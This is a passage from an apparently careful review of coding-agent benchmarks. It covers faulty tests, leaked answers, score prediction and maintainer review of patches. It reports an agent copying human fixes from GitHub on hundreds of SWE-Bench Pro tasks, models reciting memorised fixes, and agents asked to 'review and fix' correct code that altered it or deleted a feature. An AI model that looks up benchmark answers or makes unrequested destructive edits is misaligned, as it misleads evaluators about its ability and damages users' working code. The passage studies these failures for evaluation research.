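A strong model with t = 80% would score 61.6%, and a weak one with t = 10% would score 14.7%, so the grader would underrate the strong model and overrate the weak one. But no model could score above 75% under these rates, and at least one has. The real rates must differ between models, perhaps because newer models are better at guessing what the tests require.

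### Regrading the same patches

Two teams each measured these errors by changing SWE-bench Verified's tests and regrading patches from the top 30 entries on its public leaderboard.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for tests that are too strict. They gave two LLM judges each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. On 206 tasks with known answers, the judges flagged 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and 4% of the others. The judges then flagged 23% of all the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. One flagged task is to fix a date-entry field in Django, a Python web framework, that crashes on very large numbers. The tests require the repaired code to return the exact text "0-0-0", which is not in the task description.

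Aggarwal and Hu next had a model loosen the unfair requirements in SWE-bench Verified and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. With the looser tests, 61% passed. As a control, they forced the model to loosen tests that the judges considered fair, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed too. Some of the 61% are therefore probably incorrect patches that passed only because the tests were easier. If the full 61% were correct, each entry would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points.

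In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for tests that are too lenient. They added tests for code that the original tests never ran. They also had a model write plausible but wrong patches that still passed, then wrote more tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches, or 19.8%. The leading entry's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which dropped it to fifth place.

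When two tests disagree about a patch, it isn't always clear whether one is too lenient or the other too strict. Yu and colleagues' main example is a Django task about passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used only text passwords, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail on a password stored as a number. But Yu and colleagues' summary of the request doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a reviewer looking for unstated requirements might well object to a test that includes them.

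Taken at face value, the two results partly cancel out. Looser tests would raise the median entry's score by 45 tasks, or 9 points, and stronger tests would lower the average entry's score by 14.6 points, so a typical top score would be about 5 or 6 points too high. The ranking is affected more than the scores, since 28 of the 30 entries changed places in Aggarwal and Hu's regrading and all 30 did in Yu and colleagues'.

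### Leaked answers

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes benchmark tasks or answers. SWE-bench Verified is especially prone to it because its tasks come from popular open-source projects whose bug reports and fixes have been public for years.

OpenAI noticed the problem when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1. This unfair test in effect measured memory of the project's history, so a programmer as good as the model but without that memory would fail it.

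The company then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying to get them to recite the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced parts of some fixes or descriptions word for word. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identifier. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have given them away, another model checked the conversations for leaks. The test shows that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't measure how much that raised their scores.

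In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of the effect by disguising the projects. They reworded the bug reports, changed the order of the code within files, rewrote the code near each bug without changing what it did, and renamed files and functions. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. Four models' scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points, and renaming lowered them the most.

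The drop is more likely to come from the models' familiarity with the code than from the disguise making the tasks harder. When Chen and colleagues disguised tasks created after the models' release, pass rates held up, although the models needed more steps. Familiarity can mean knowing a codebase as well as remembering an answer. Most of the extra steps were spent finding the right code, and knowing Django's codebase helps with work on Django but not with a company's private code. The four models were small or fairly old, and newer ones may depend more or less on familiar names.

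Scale AI designed SWE-Bench Pro to avoid contamination. It took the public tasks from projects with strong copyleft licences, which it hoped would deter AI companies from training on the code. This seems to have helped somewhat, as OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of memorisation in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory.

But an agent with internet access can download a fix instead of remembering it. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) revised the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* and found that one leading model had copied the human solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of them. The other 114 make up 16% of the public set. Dan and colleagues also cite a separate revision in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes.

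Some agents look up answers less often. When Dan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 open internet access, it contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs. A score from a test with open internet access may therefore reflect how readily a model searches for the solution as well as how well it can write one.

### How much of the gap could defects explain?

Critics blame the gap between high scores and practical usefulness on testing skills separately. Another explanation is that broken tasks and leaked answers make the scores wrong. On this view, testing skills separately contributes little to the gap.

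On SWE-bench Verified, lenient tests add about 15 points to a typical top score, familiarity adds another 6 to 14, and strict tests take away about 9. Together they would inflate the score by roughly 12 to 20 points. The sum is rough because the estimates come from different models. They also probably overlap, since a patch can be both partly remembered and wrong, so the true figure may well be lower. If usefulness falls short of the score by much more than 20 points, these defects can't fully explain the gap.

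SWE-Bench Pro offers a more direct check, because Dan and colleagues have repaired it. They work at Scale AI, which made the original, and at Reflection AI. They had 23 engineers spend 404 hours on the review, and they discarded 89 tasks and repaired 391. Before the engineers' corrections to a task's instructions could go in, a second engineer who had not seen the original had to solve the task from the new text. The team also cut off internet access and graded each patch in a clean copy of the project. (Their 480 faulty tasks are far more than OpenAI found, partly because in 223 cases the only change specific to the task was to its grading files.)

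With broken tasks and looked-up answers removed, Claude Opus 5 still solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and the weakest of the eleven systems solved 87.2%. If these two problems were the main reason scores exceed usefulness, removing them should have lowered the scores. Unless Opus 5 can also handle about 99% of the changes developers ask for, the gap between scores and usefulness has other causes.

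One possible cause is that the models memorized the human fixes, which were all public before the companies released these models. The repairs did not address this. Another possible cause is the repairs themselves. Most of the 119 tasks repaired for unstated requirements gained a line or two stating something needed to pass the tests, such as an exact value or a function's arguments. That makes a test fairer, but people who ask for software changes often leave out such details, and part of a programmer's job is to find out what they want. A third possibility, which the critics stress, is that the patches work but are poor in ways the tests don't check. Maintainers' reviews of passing patches can settle this, unlike pass rates.

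Defects can also produce false evidence for the critics. Faulty instructions caused some of the failures on SWE-Bench Pro that could naturally be attributed to an inability to combine several skills in longer tasks. The best models were scoring 23.3% on that benchmark when they were scoring around 75% on SWE-bench Verified. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks whose instructions they had repaired. Before the repairs, every system had failed 18 of them, and afterwards all the leading systems solved 15. Combined tests are particularly prone to this problem because bigger tasks have more requirements, which creates more chances for a test to check something that nobody wrote down.

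## Do separate scores predict performance on combined tasks?

Running an agent benchmark can cost thousands of dollars, while asking a model a short question costs about a cent. If a model's scores on short questions reliably predicted its agent scores, separate tests would be good enough for many purposes, even though a model can in principle pass each one and still fail the combined task. Researchers have tested whether they do by comparing many models' scores on many tests.

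### Predicting agent scores from 100 short questions

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to predict combined performance from separate scores, and the best evidence in favour of separate tests. It used short questions to predict how 14 models would score on four agent benchmarks. Two are SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multimodal. In SWT-Bench, the agent writes tests that expose a reported bug, and in GAIA, it answers research questions that require web browsing and other tools. All the agent scores come from a single harness, OpenHands.

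The roughly 44,000 short questions come from 19 benchmarks in which the model doesn't act as an agent. These include HumanEval, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, and tests of mathematics, planning, general knowledge and image understanding. Running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a HumanEval puzzle costs about 0.4 cents, compared with $1.19 for a SWE-bench Verified task.

For each agent benchmark, the method works like this:

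1. **Hold out a model.** The researchers set one model's agent score aside and work with the other 13.
2. **Choose 100 questions.** For every question, they calculate how closely the 13 models' results on it follow their order on the agent benchmark. (A question that better agents tend to get *wrong* is useful too.) Some places go to the questions with the closest link. The rest go to questions that also have high leverage, meaning that they contribute a lot to the main differences between models across the whole pool.
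3. **Fit the weights.** A regression finds the weights w for which the sum w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀ best matches the 13 known agent scores, where xᵢ is a model's score on question i. Because an agent benchmark has only a few hundred tasks, the researchers fit the weights to 300 randomly resampled versions of those scores, so that no single task matters too much.
4. **Predict.** They apply the weights to the held-out model's answers and compare the prediction with its real agent score. Then they start again with another model held out, until all 14 have had a turn.

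A second regression predicts which of two models is the better agent. In the results below, a rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order of the models matched the real order exactly, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. Guessing would put 50% of pairs in the right order.

| Agent benchmark | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
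| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 points | 0.81 | 84% |

The questions cost less than 1% as much as the full agent benchmarks. Even 25 questions predicted performance almost as well, with an average error of 4.0 points and a rank correlation of 0.83.

The researchers chose the questions without looking at the held-out model's agent score, so they can't have picked ones that happened to fit it. But they did tune a few settings based on how accurate the held-out predictions were, which can make the results look better than they are when there are only 14 models. They also give no margins of error.

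The method did worst at ordering models on SWE-bench Verified, and its small error there is easy to achieve. Song and colleagues also tried Lasso, a standard technique, which was off by only 2.8 points on that benchmark even though its rank correlation was 0.15, close to guessing. The models' scores must be so close together that even a poor method can't miss by much. The benchmark itself also can't reliably order models that are a point or two apart, because the standard error for a model that passes 70% of 500 tasks is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 points. SWE-bench Verified is therefore a weak test of whether short questions can predict agent performance, and the SWT-Bench result is more convincing.

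### Why visual puzzles predict bug fixing

Of *PACE*'s 100 questions for SWE-bench Verified, 34 are about screenshots of web pages and 29 are visual puzzles. Only seven involve writing code and 12 involve calling tools, although SWE-bench Verified is a text-only test of fixing code.

Song and colleagues explain that most of the 14 models can already answer the coding questions, so those questions don't help tell the models apart, but the visual questions do. PACE therefore shows that better agents also tend to be better at other things, including things the agent's job doesn't require, but it doesn't show that coding and tool-calling skills add up to agent performance.

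Some of the questions may have been chosen only because their results matched the agent rankings by chance. Suppose that six of the 13 models get a question right at random. There are 1,716 possible groups of six, so the chance that these are exactly the six best agents or exactly the six worst is 2 in 1,716, or 1 in 858. In a pool of 44,000 such questions, about 50 would split the models this way by chance. Song and colleagues caution against reading much into the weight of any single question.

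This also makes the predictions easy to game. A developer could raise a model's predicted SWE-bench score by training it on visual puzzles, without making it any better at fixing bugs. Song and colleagues suggest changing the questions regularly or keeping them secret.

### One factor behind most of the scores

The usual explanation for such a link is a general ability that affects nearly every test. Researchers look for this ability with *factor analysis*. They start with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then choose a single number for each model (the *factor*) and a weight for each benchmark so that multiplying them reproduces the table as closely as possible, after adjusting for each benchmark's average and spread. One number per model is nearly enough if the models that do well on one benchmark do well on all of them, but each model would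 need at least two if coding and mathematics were unrelated.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports an analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks, in which one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores overall. Each benchmark's *loading*, its correlation with that factor, was above 0.76. The square of the loading is the share of the variation in a benchmark's scores that the factor accounts for, so the factor accounted for about 58% or more of the variation in each benchmark.

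The paper treats this as a weakness of the benchmarks because it suggests that many of them measure the same thing. One exception was a set of visual pattern puzzles. Models' scores on these puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks, although at most ten models were tested on them.

Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, sorted benchmarks into categories and compared the correlations between pairs of benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.68 for pairs in the same category and 0.79 for pairs in different categories. If the categories corresponded to separate abilities, pairs in the same category should have had the higher correlation.

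Some of this agreement arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI points out that this makes benchmarks look more closely related when the scores cover a long period than when they come only from current models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component accounted for 90% of the variation across 19 models and five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and code. The figure fell to 77% after Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's steady improvement over time. Release dates therefore explain some of this general factor, but not most of it.

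### Using a single number to predict scores

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different approach. They assumed that one number could describe each model and then checked how well the assumption worked. Their formula is

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α is 2, a model whose capability is half a unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model half a unit below it should score 27%.

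Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. They calculated this figure from the same scores they had used for the fit, so it shows how well the formula describes those scores more than how well it predicts new ones.

They also compared the capability numbers with *time horizons*, which measure how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops to a set level. The capability numbers accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), while the typical single benchmark accounted for 62%. SWE-bench Verified scores predicted time horizons less accurately than guessing the average for every model. That result is uncertain because few models had scores on both measures, but it suggests that a broad mixture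 of tests can predict performance on long tasks better than a single coding benchmark.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than the formula predicted from its capability number, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a similar pattern using principal component analysis, a method closely related to factor analysis. There was one large component and a second that was borderline distinguishable from noise. The article describes a model that scores high on the second component as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision", and apparently bad at mathematics too.

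"Bad" here means bad relative to the model's overall level. When the first component raises every score, the second has to raise some scores and lower others, because the method requires the two to be unrelated. The second component therefore doesn't show that training a model to be a better agent makes it worse at mathematics. The same caution applies to Krakauer's finding that the correlations left between the five benchmarks after removing the general component are mostly negative, averaging −0.24. With five benchmarks that have nearly equal weights, that average has to be close to −0.25, whatever the models are like.

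The second component is small, but it matters for choosing a coding agent. The leading models are often close in general capability, and even models with the same general capability can differ in how good they are as agents.

### When general scores fail to predict

In some comparisons, separate scores predict almost nothing about performance on combined tasks. In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) wanted to know early in a model's training whether it would become a good agent. They looked at about a dozen *base models*, which have learned from large amounts of text but have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They compared these models' published scores on general knowledge, school mathematics and short coding problems with the finished models' scores on agent benchmarks.

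The correlations were weak, and most were negative. Six of the models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but their finished versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified spanned 30 points. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on the mathematics test, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 scored above 92, yet all three ended up with similar SWE-bench scores.

Qin and colleagues argue that single-question tests miss the cycle of planning, acting and responding to feedback that makes up an agent's work. Their data fit other explanations too. When models score within two points of one another on a test, the differences are mostly noise and have little predictive value. The base models also went through different further training before they were tested as agents, and some companies focus that training on agent work.

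Their own solution was another set of separate questions, taken from records of successful agent runs. In one type, a model sees the first steps of a bug fix and must give the next command. In others, it must pick the best next plan, the faulty piece of code or the correct patch. Scores on these questions correlated much more strongly with SWE-bench Verified scores, though across fewer models. So separate questions can predict performance on an agent's whole job if they are drawn from that job.

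However, the correlation became stronger when Qin and colleagues left out the questions with the longest records, even though long records are closest to what an agent has to deal with. Also, the base version of GLM-4.5 scored 0% on writing the next command in a bug fix, while its finished version was among the best at SWE-bench. The base version may have struggled with long inputs or the required format, which later training can fix.

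Krakauer also reports a correlation of just 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so skill at short coding puzzles and difficult knowledge questions looked almost unrelated. But only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks in that comparison. MMLU-Pro is also too new to have scores for older models, and leading models were already getting about 90% on HumanEval when it appeared. As with the MMLU scores, this left little variation to predict.

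These failures are compatible with PACE's success. Qin and colleagues used whole benchmarks on which most models had similar scores, while Song and colleagues searched 44,000 questions for those on which models still performed differently. A benchmark that models have nearly mastered predicts poorly even if it measures a relevant skill. This makes it harder to rely on separate tests, because the most obviously relevant ones, such as short coding problems, are often the first that models master.

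### Does any test measure a single skill?

Correlations between tests would be less surprising if each test already drew on many abilities. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Benchmark Profiling* by deliberately damaging models. They defined ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning, recalling details from a passage and understanding the order of events, and had a model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. They used the questions to find the internal weights that mattered most for each ability. Then they set those weights to zero, about 1% of the weights in certain layers, and reran ten ordinary benchmarks.

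Their measure of how much a benchmark depends on an ability is

impact = (original score − damaged score) / (original score − chance score).

Suppose a model scores 75% on a test with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%. If researchers disable an ability and the score falls to 65%, the impact is the 10-point drop divided by the model's original 50-point lead over guessing, or 0.2.

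Every benchmark depended on more than one ability. LogiQA, which is meant to test logical reasoning, depended more on understanding the order of events and on common sense than on deduction. HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems, had the largest impacts, and MBPP depended on nearly all ten abilities.

The experiment covered only three small models, with 7 or 8 billion weights each. Another possible explanation for the coding results is that almost any damage to a model might lower its coding score, whichever ability the damage was meant to disable, because one wrong character can make a program fail.

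If the finding holds, the score on a single-trait benchmark mainly reflects one trait, but solving even a short puzzle takes a mixture of abilities. That would help explain the general factor without a single underlying ability. Krakauer notes that the psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this argument about human intelligence in 1916. Thomson argued that if every test draws on a large sample of small abilities, the samples overlap and the scores will correlate.

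HumanEval would still not be a test of agent work, because a model can solve every puzzle in it without recovering from a failed command, choosing a tool or writing code that other people can maintain. Kim and colleagues' ten abilities don't include any of these skills.

### Ranking models and measuring what they can do

Separate scores can rank models correctly and still overstate joint success, as with the three imaginary models described earlier. This remains true even when the separate scores predict the combined ones perfectly. Suppose that four models always score exactly 30 points lower on a combined test than on separate tests:

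| Model | Separate score | Combined score | Combined score predicted by regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 65% | 65% |
| B | 85% | 55% | 55% |
| C | 75% | 45% | 45% |
| D | 65% | 35% | 35% |

Each combined score is 30 points below the model's separate score, so a regression that subtracts 30 predicts it exactly. But anyone who reads model A's 95% as its success rate on combined jobs will expect it to complete 95 out of 100, when it will complete only 65.

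PACE's average error of 3.8 points is the difference between the regression's prediction and the agent score, after the regression has corrected for any consistent gap between separate scores and agent scores. The separate scores themselves can therefore differ from agent scores by more than 3.8 points. Song and colleagues could make that correction only because they already had agent results for the other 13 models. Their method reduces how often someone has to run the agent benchmark, but can't replace it entirely.

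The correction also has to stay valid for new models. If a company released model E with a separate score of 95% and a gap of only 15 points, the regression would predict a combined score of 65% when the true score was 80%. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for models with a new design or training method, and they recommend regularly adding recent models to the data.

Epoch AI makes a similar conversion with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. For each benchmark, a curve fitted to real results gives the expected score for a model with a given index value. A company could use such a curve to estimate how many of its own software tasks a model would complete, but someone would first have to test several models on those tasks.

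A gap in scores also doesn't show how much ability is missing. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small change in a benchmark score can reflect a large change in capability, or the reverse. Getting six questions out of ten right instead of four doesn't make someone 50% better at mathematics. The 30 points in the example have a clear meaning only as a count of jobs in that particular set.

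PACE also reproduces the faults of the scores it predicts. Even a perfect prediction of SWE-bench Verified scores would count as successes the wrong patches that its tests accept and the fixes that models remember from training. None of the four agent benchmarks checks whether code is readable or whether a maintainer would merge it, so predicting their scores doesn't test the critics' claim about practical usefulness. Researchers could fit the same kind of regression to maintainers' decisions, but they would need decisions for a dozen or more models on the same tasks.

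## Experiments that change the grader or the conditions

Comparing scores across many models can show that two tests agree, but not why a score differs from practical usefulness. Experiments can get closer to a cause by keeping the models and tasks the same and changing one thing, such as who grades the patches, what the agent knows about the task, or which tools it has.

### Maintainers grade the patches

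In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an experiment that changed the grader. It took patches that five models from 2024 and 2025 had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks and asked project maintainers whether they would merge them. The four maintainers work on scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest, which are three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 patches on GitHub, much as they would review any contribution, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. It asked them not to reject a patch for lacking tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

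Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests and 31, covering 27 tasks, had failed. METR used the failed patches to check its assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. A valid patch had failed on only one of the 27 tasks. But METR didn't choose those tasks at random, and Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged overly strict tests in 23% of the benchmark. If good patches fail the tests more often than METR assumed, the gap between the two graders is smaller than METR reports.

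Maintainers also disagree with one another and change their minds. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of them, so a model that wrote equally good patches would also get about 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which gives a model with 34% of its patches accepted an adjusted score of 50%.

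On average, the acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards, with a standard error of 2.7. If A is the average test score and M the average acceptance rate, then

A − M = 34.9  and  A − M / 0.68 = 24.2.

Solving these gives the averages below.

| Measure | Average for the five models |
|---|---|
| Passed SWE-bench's tests | 57.6% |
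| Maintainers accepted | 22.7% |
| Maintainers accepted, adjusted | 33.4% |

After the adjustment, then, maintainers would turn down about 42% of the patches that pass the tests. METR describes this as roughly half.

The uncertainty is larger than the standard error of 2.7 suggests, because METR treated the 68% as exact. That figure comes from 47 human patches and has a standard error of nearly 7 points. A true figure of 61% would make the gap about 20 points, and 75% would make it about 27. The 68% may also be too high, and the gap overstated, if some maintainers recognised patches that their own project had merged. Neither problem comes close to eliminating the gap, which appeared in all three projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

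### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection: the patch didn't properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The first two reasons mean that SWE-bench's tests accepted a faulty patch, while the third is about code quality rather than whether the code works.

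Part of the gap therefore comes from the kind of lenient tests that Yu and colleagues tried to fix. Their stronger tests lowered leaderboard scores by an average of 14.6 points. The patches were different, but if a similar correction applied here, lenient tests could account for more than half of METR's 24-point gap. Code quality, which benchmarks such as FrontierCode try to measure, would account for much of the rest.

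The mix of reasons for failure also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't fix the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was clearly worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

GPT-5's weakness shows up when METR converts the results to time horizons, here for a 50% success rate.

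| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when graded by the tests and joint last when graded by the maintainers. The critics would expect this kind of reordering, but these rankings are weak evidence for it. SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length, so METR had to extrapolate to get the figures, and it considers only the overall drop reliable.

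METR's finding about progress is also too weak to show whether the gap between the test score and the adjusted acceptance rate is widening. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but with a standard error of 5.5, the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20 points, so the true difference could be zero. The trend lines are based on only five models. Leaving out GPT-5, which wasn't the top scorer when it came out, cuts the difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend goes the other way.

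They do show that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean that a model can close 60% of issues without further human work. METR thinks this makes it slightly less surprising that experienced open-source developers took 20% longer with AI tools in early 2025, as it had found earlier.

### Does feedback close the gap?

The agents in METR's experiment had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human programmer normally revises a patch after a critical review and resubmits it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it expects that better instructions and feedback would solve many of the problems.

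Newer models' first attempts still often work but fail to meet reviewers' requirements. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turned human reviewers' comments on real pull requests into automated tests. Of the 644 working patches that four models produced, 221 (34.3%) failed these tests. The best model, GPT-5.5, wrote working code for 74.9% of tasks, but its code passed the reviewer-based tests as well on only 52.8%. The stricter grading lowered the scores but didn't change the ranking of the four models.

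In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) report the largest improvement from feedback. They rebuilt 129 tasks from real conversations between users and coding agents, and an LLM judge scored each result on 11 criteria. Correctness counted for 50% of the score, code quality for 35% and user experience for 15%. Other models turned the judge's criticisms into instructions, and each agent then revised its own work. Scores rose by an average of 10.05 points across 19 combinations of model and harness, and by as much as 19.28 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code. However, the same rubric produced both the feedback and the final score, so the instructions may have steered agents towards what the rubric rewards, and a different grader might find a smaller improvement.

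Feedback helps strong models much less when tests determine success. In *SWE-Review*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to review patches and found that revising a patch after a review helped 3.7 times as much as generating new patches. But weaker models got most of the benefit. LegoFactory (2026) reports that the reviewer correctly accepted or rejected 82% of the patches by GLM-5, the strongest model it reviewed, yet its comments raised that model's success rate by only 0.4 points.

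*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar result. GPT-5.5 reviewed its own patches for 470 SWE-bench Verified tasks, following a set of checking procedures but running no tests. The number of patches that passed rose from 380 to 385. Across the wider experiment, the review also changed 86 of 405 patches that passed both before and after. Those edits might have made the code cleaner or messier, but SWE-bench's tests can't detect the difference.

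More review isn't always better, either. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked agents to "review and fix" five pull requests that were already correct. Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed the code in all 25 of its runs. Claude Fable 5.1 changed it in 20 and deleted the new feature in the other five. When an outside checking program reported no problems, the agents left the code alone every time. A vague request to improve a patch may therefore lead an agent to damage it, while specific and accurate feedback can prevent needless changes.

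None of these experiments sent revised patches back to maintainers, so it is still unknown whether a round or two of ordinary code review would remove most of METR's 24 points.

### Realistic requests

A SWE-bench issue is often a careful report with steps to reproduce the bug. People who use coding agents tend to write requests more like "this crashes on empty input, fix it". *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025) rewrote benchmark issues in the style of these requests, but changed their content and wording together, so it couldn't show which mattered.

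*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) separated them. The researchers first compared 718 real opening requests to coding agents with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. In 88% of the real requests, the user stated only the problem or the wanted feature, sometimes with a stray detail such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions were that sparse.

The team then made several versions of each task:

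1. A language model sorted the sentences of the original description by type. For a bug, the types were the problem, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the bug, details of the user's system, and anything else. For a new feature, they were the feature, the motivation, and anything else.
2. The model rewrote the text in a casual style, keeping code and error messages unchanged.
3. The researchers kept 381 tasks that contained every type of information and passed a quality check.
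4. They gave agents a version with only the problem or feature, or with that and the miscellaneous details, in about the proportions found in real requests.

The code, the tests and the harness stayed the same. Each model attempted every task three times.

| Model | Original description | Realistic request | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 |
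| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 |

The average loss was 6.4 points. Every model lost between 10% and 16% of its original score, and the order barely changed. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second, overtaking two models that had been no more than a point ahead. The paper reports that MiMo gained a statistically significant 3.7 points on Qwen3.7 Plus, but the averages in the table give only 1.5. On this evidence, the usual descriptions overstate how well all the models would do with ordinary requests, but the resulting ranking is still fairly accurate.

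To find out which information mattered, the researchers removed one type at a time for four of the models. Neither the casual style nor the removal of the steps to reproduce the bug or the details of the user's system made a consistent difference. Removing the desired behaviour from a bug report lowered success by 8.0 points on average. Removing the motivation from a feature request lowered it by 3.4 points, although the effect was clear for only one of the four models.

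The loss isn't purely due to a lack of ability, because removing the desired behaviour from a task description can leave the kind of underspecified task that OpenAI's auditors counted as broken. The agents in *RealSWE* couldn't ask for clarification, as a programmer at work would. *RealSWE* also didn't test the strongest current models.

### Requirements that arrive one at a time

In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) ran each of 75 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-Atlas and DeepSWE in two ways. In one, the agent got the complete instructions at the start. In the other, a language model played a user whom the agent could question. This user began with a vague request, inspected the agent's code, and then added requirements and corrections one at a time. The researchers based the user, a terse senior developer who cares about details, on real conversations.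 Both versions used the same final tests.

| Model | Complete instructions | Requirements one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

The two best models lost about half of their successes, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost none and rose from last place to third. These results fit the critics' view better than the *RealSWE* results do, because a second demand hurt some models much more than others. The numbers are rough because the researchers ran the complete instructions only once, and with 75 tasks a score near 50% has a standard error of about 6 points. The top two models' losses are much larger than that, but the differences between the bottom three are not.

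A model classified the causes of 287 failed runs, attributing about a third to coding mistakes and another third to requirements the agent had heard earlier and forgotten. Keeping track of requirements over a long conversation is part of agentic execution, and a single complete instruction hardly tests it. But about 12% of the causes were requirements the simulated user had never mentioned, which was not the agent's fault. The results also depended on the simulated user's personality. In one comparison, GPT-5.5 solved 29.3% of the tasks with a user who simply answered questions and 25.3% with the demanding user.

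In this experiment, being able to talk to a user didn't automatically make up for a vague request. The feedback came with new demands, so the result doesn't show that reviewing a finished patch is useless. A score on complete instructions measures how well a model can carry out a specification that someone else has written.

### Letting a tool-using agent write code

Benchmarks can also understate ability by withholding a tool that the agent would have at work. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting planner. A user might ask the agent to make a playlist of all the songs in their favourites that are no longer available. The agent has to find them with the service's search and listing functions, then add each one. As in τ-bench, the grader checks the final database, and a nearly complete playlist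 gets no credit.

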